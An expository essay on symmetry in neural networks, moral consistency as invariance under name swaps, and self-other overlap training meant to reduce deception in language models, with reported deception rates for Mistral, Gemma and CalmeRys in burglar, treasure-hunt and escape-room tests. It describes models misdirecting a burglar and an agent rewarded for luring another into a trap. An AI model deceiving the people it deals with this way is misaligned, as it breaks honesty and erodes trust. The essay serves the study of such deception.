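When a network gives different outputs for two inputs that should get the same one, the symmetry may still hold without exception. *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity* (2026) shows that a trained model can break a symmetry in perfectly symmetric data because it is too small. Symmetry groups features into blocks, so a detector of horizontal edges, for example, belongs with a detector of vertical ones. If each block has two features, a model with room for three may learn one whole block and half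 of another, because the third feature reduces its error even though it breaks the symmetry.

To test whether a model's size is causing its asymmetry, the designer first checks that the data are symmetric, then varies the size. If size is the cause, the asymmetry should drop sharply whenever the model has room for exactly a whole number of blocks, and the asymmetric model should have a lower loss than the best symmetric model of the same size. Averaging over the transformations restores the symmetry, but the averaged model needs room for every block it uses, and compressing it into a smaller model can bring the asymmetry back.

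### Moral consistency under a change of names

One speculative proposal for aligning AI treats moral consistency as a form of equivariance. If a model recommends reporting an employee who embezzled money, it should recommend the same when the employee has a different name. The hope is that this would help models generalise, as symmetry does in image recognition, where a single example teaches a network about many others. A model that learns one killing was wrong shouldn't need separate lessons for killings that differ only in irrelevant details, such as the killer's name or what the killer ate for lunch afterwards.

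A name doesn't normally affect whether embezzlement is wrong. But names can suggest a person's sex, religion or nationality, which sometimes matters. After an apparently random assault, for example, the victim's name could be a reason to ask whether the attacker chose them for belonging to a minority. The proposal's own advocate doubts that the right follow-up questions are the same for every name. The verdict on the attacker is a better candidate for invariance than the whole conversation.

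Suppose a designer wants a model's recommended sentence to stay the same when only the defendant's name changes. Data are a poor basis for deciding whether to build in this symmetry. If the model learns from court records in which judges punished one ethnic group more harshly, names will help predict the sentence, so a method that drops any symmetry the data contradict would drop this one. The designer wants equal treatment because it is fair, whether or not past decisions were equal.

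Nobody has shown how to build such a principle into a language model's architecture the way convolution builds in shift symmetry, and the proposal suggests starting with models that produce two-word sentences. A simpler option is to replace names with neutral labels, such as "person 1", before the model reads the text. This makes the output exactly independent of the names, but it also removes them where they matter. A designer could limit the replacement to the step that reaches a verdict.

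One-sided transfer would suit some requests about named people. If a model refuses to help someone stalk one private person, it should refuse to help them stalk any other. But its willingness to write satire about a head of state doesn't mean it should write the same piece about a classmate.

A test could begin with "Anna stole from Maria". Swapping the names should make the model report Maria instead of Anna, as equivariance requires. Replacing "stole from" with "repaid" should remove the reason to report anyone. A model that always reported the victim would pass the name-swap test, so the designer would also have to check that the model reports the right person.

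### Representing oneself and others alike

The second proposal concerns deception. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, train a model to have similar internal activity when it processes text about itself and text about someone else. They took the idea from research on empathy that links altruism to an overlap between the brain's responses to one's own distress and to other people's.

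The training prompts come in pairs that differ only in who is involved. In one scenario, the model wants to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob wants to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. The training loss is the mean squared difference between the model's activations on the two prompts at one layer.

In the main test scenario, the model and Bob both want an expensive object, and only the model knows which of two rooms holds it. Bob asks which room it is, and pointing him to the wrong one counts as deception. The training had a large effect, while telling the models to be honest had almost none. In two other scenarios, a treasure hunt and an escape room, all three models were deceptive at least 98.8% of the time before training.

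| Model | Deception in main test: before → after | Treasure hunt, after | Escape room, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% → 17.3% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% → 9.4% | 0% | 6.6% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% → 2.7% | 0% | 0.5% |

The two larger models applied the training to both new stories. Mistral's deception fell by about 40 points in the escape room but hardly changed in the treasure hunt. But all the stories offer a choice between two places, so the models may have learned to name the place with the valuable object no matter who asks.

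The main difficulty is deciding what stays the same when self and other are swapped. The object is in the same room whoever asks, so an honest answer doesn't change. But goals, beliefs and duties differ between people. Critics point out that when a user wants coffee, an assistant should bring the user one, not get one for itself. The burglar story has a similar problem, because an assistant guarding a house should neither lie to a burglar nor reveal where the valuables are, but the story only lets it choose between two rooms, with no way to decline.

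This symmetry is soft. The loss covers only one layer and a few prompt templates, so it guarantees nothing elsewhere. It is also equally small whether the model becomes as honest with Bob as it is with itself or starts to mislead itself the way it misleads Bob. Carauleanu and colleagues mention self-deception as a possible failure, though they expect that believing falsehoods would hurt a model's performance.

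One test did require the output to change. The model and Bob have seen the same object in different places, and the model has to say where Bob thinks the object is. After training, Mistral and Gemma still answered correctly every time, while CalmeRys fell from 100% to 95.2%. So the models could still distinguish Bob's beliefs from their own. The test didn't cover goals or duties.

*Mine or Yours?* (2026) gives two models different priorities for choosing a delivery service, such as speed for one and reliability for the other, and checks whether either model answers questions about its own priorities with its partner's. The study did not involve overlap training, but asking the same questions before and after such training would show whether the training causes this confusion.

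Carauleanu and colleagues also trained a simulated agent that earned reward for luring another agent into a trap. After further training with the overlap loss, and with that reward still in place, it behaved much more like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive. Another objection is that a model benefits from representing itself and others differently, so more training on ordinary tasks could undo the overlap. The experiment doesn't settle this, because the overlap loss stayed on throughout the further training. A direct test would switch it off, continue training with the reward for deception and see whether the deception returned.

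*Artificial Empathy* (2026) calls the method "primarily intuition-driven" and notes that it depends on correctly finding where a model represents itself and others. In Gemma, for example, deception fell by about 90 points, but the overlap between these representations didn't change on average in the multi-layer perceptron layers. An increase appeared only in the attention layers. A designer who wanted to use overlap as a sign of honesty would have to know in advance which layers to measure.
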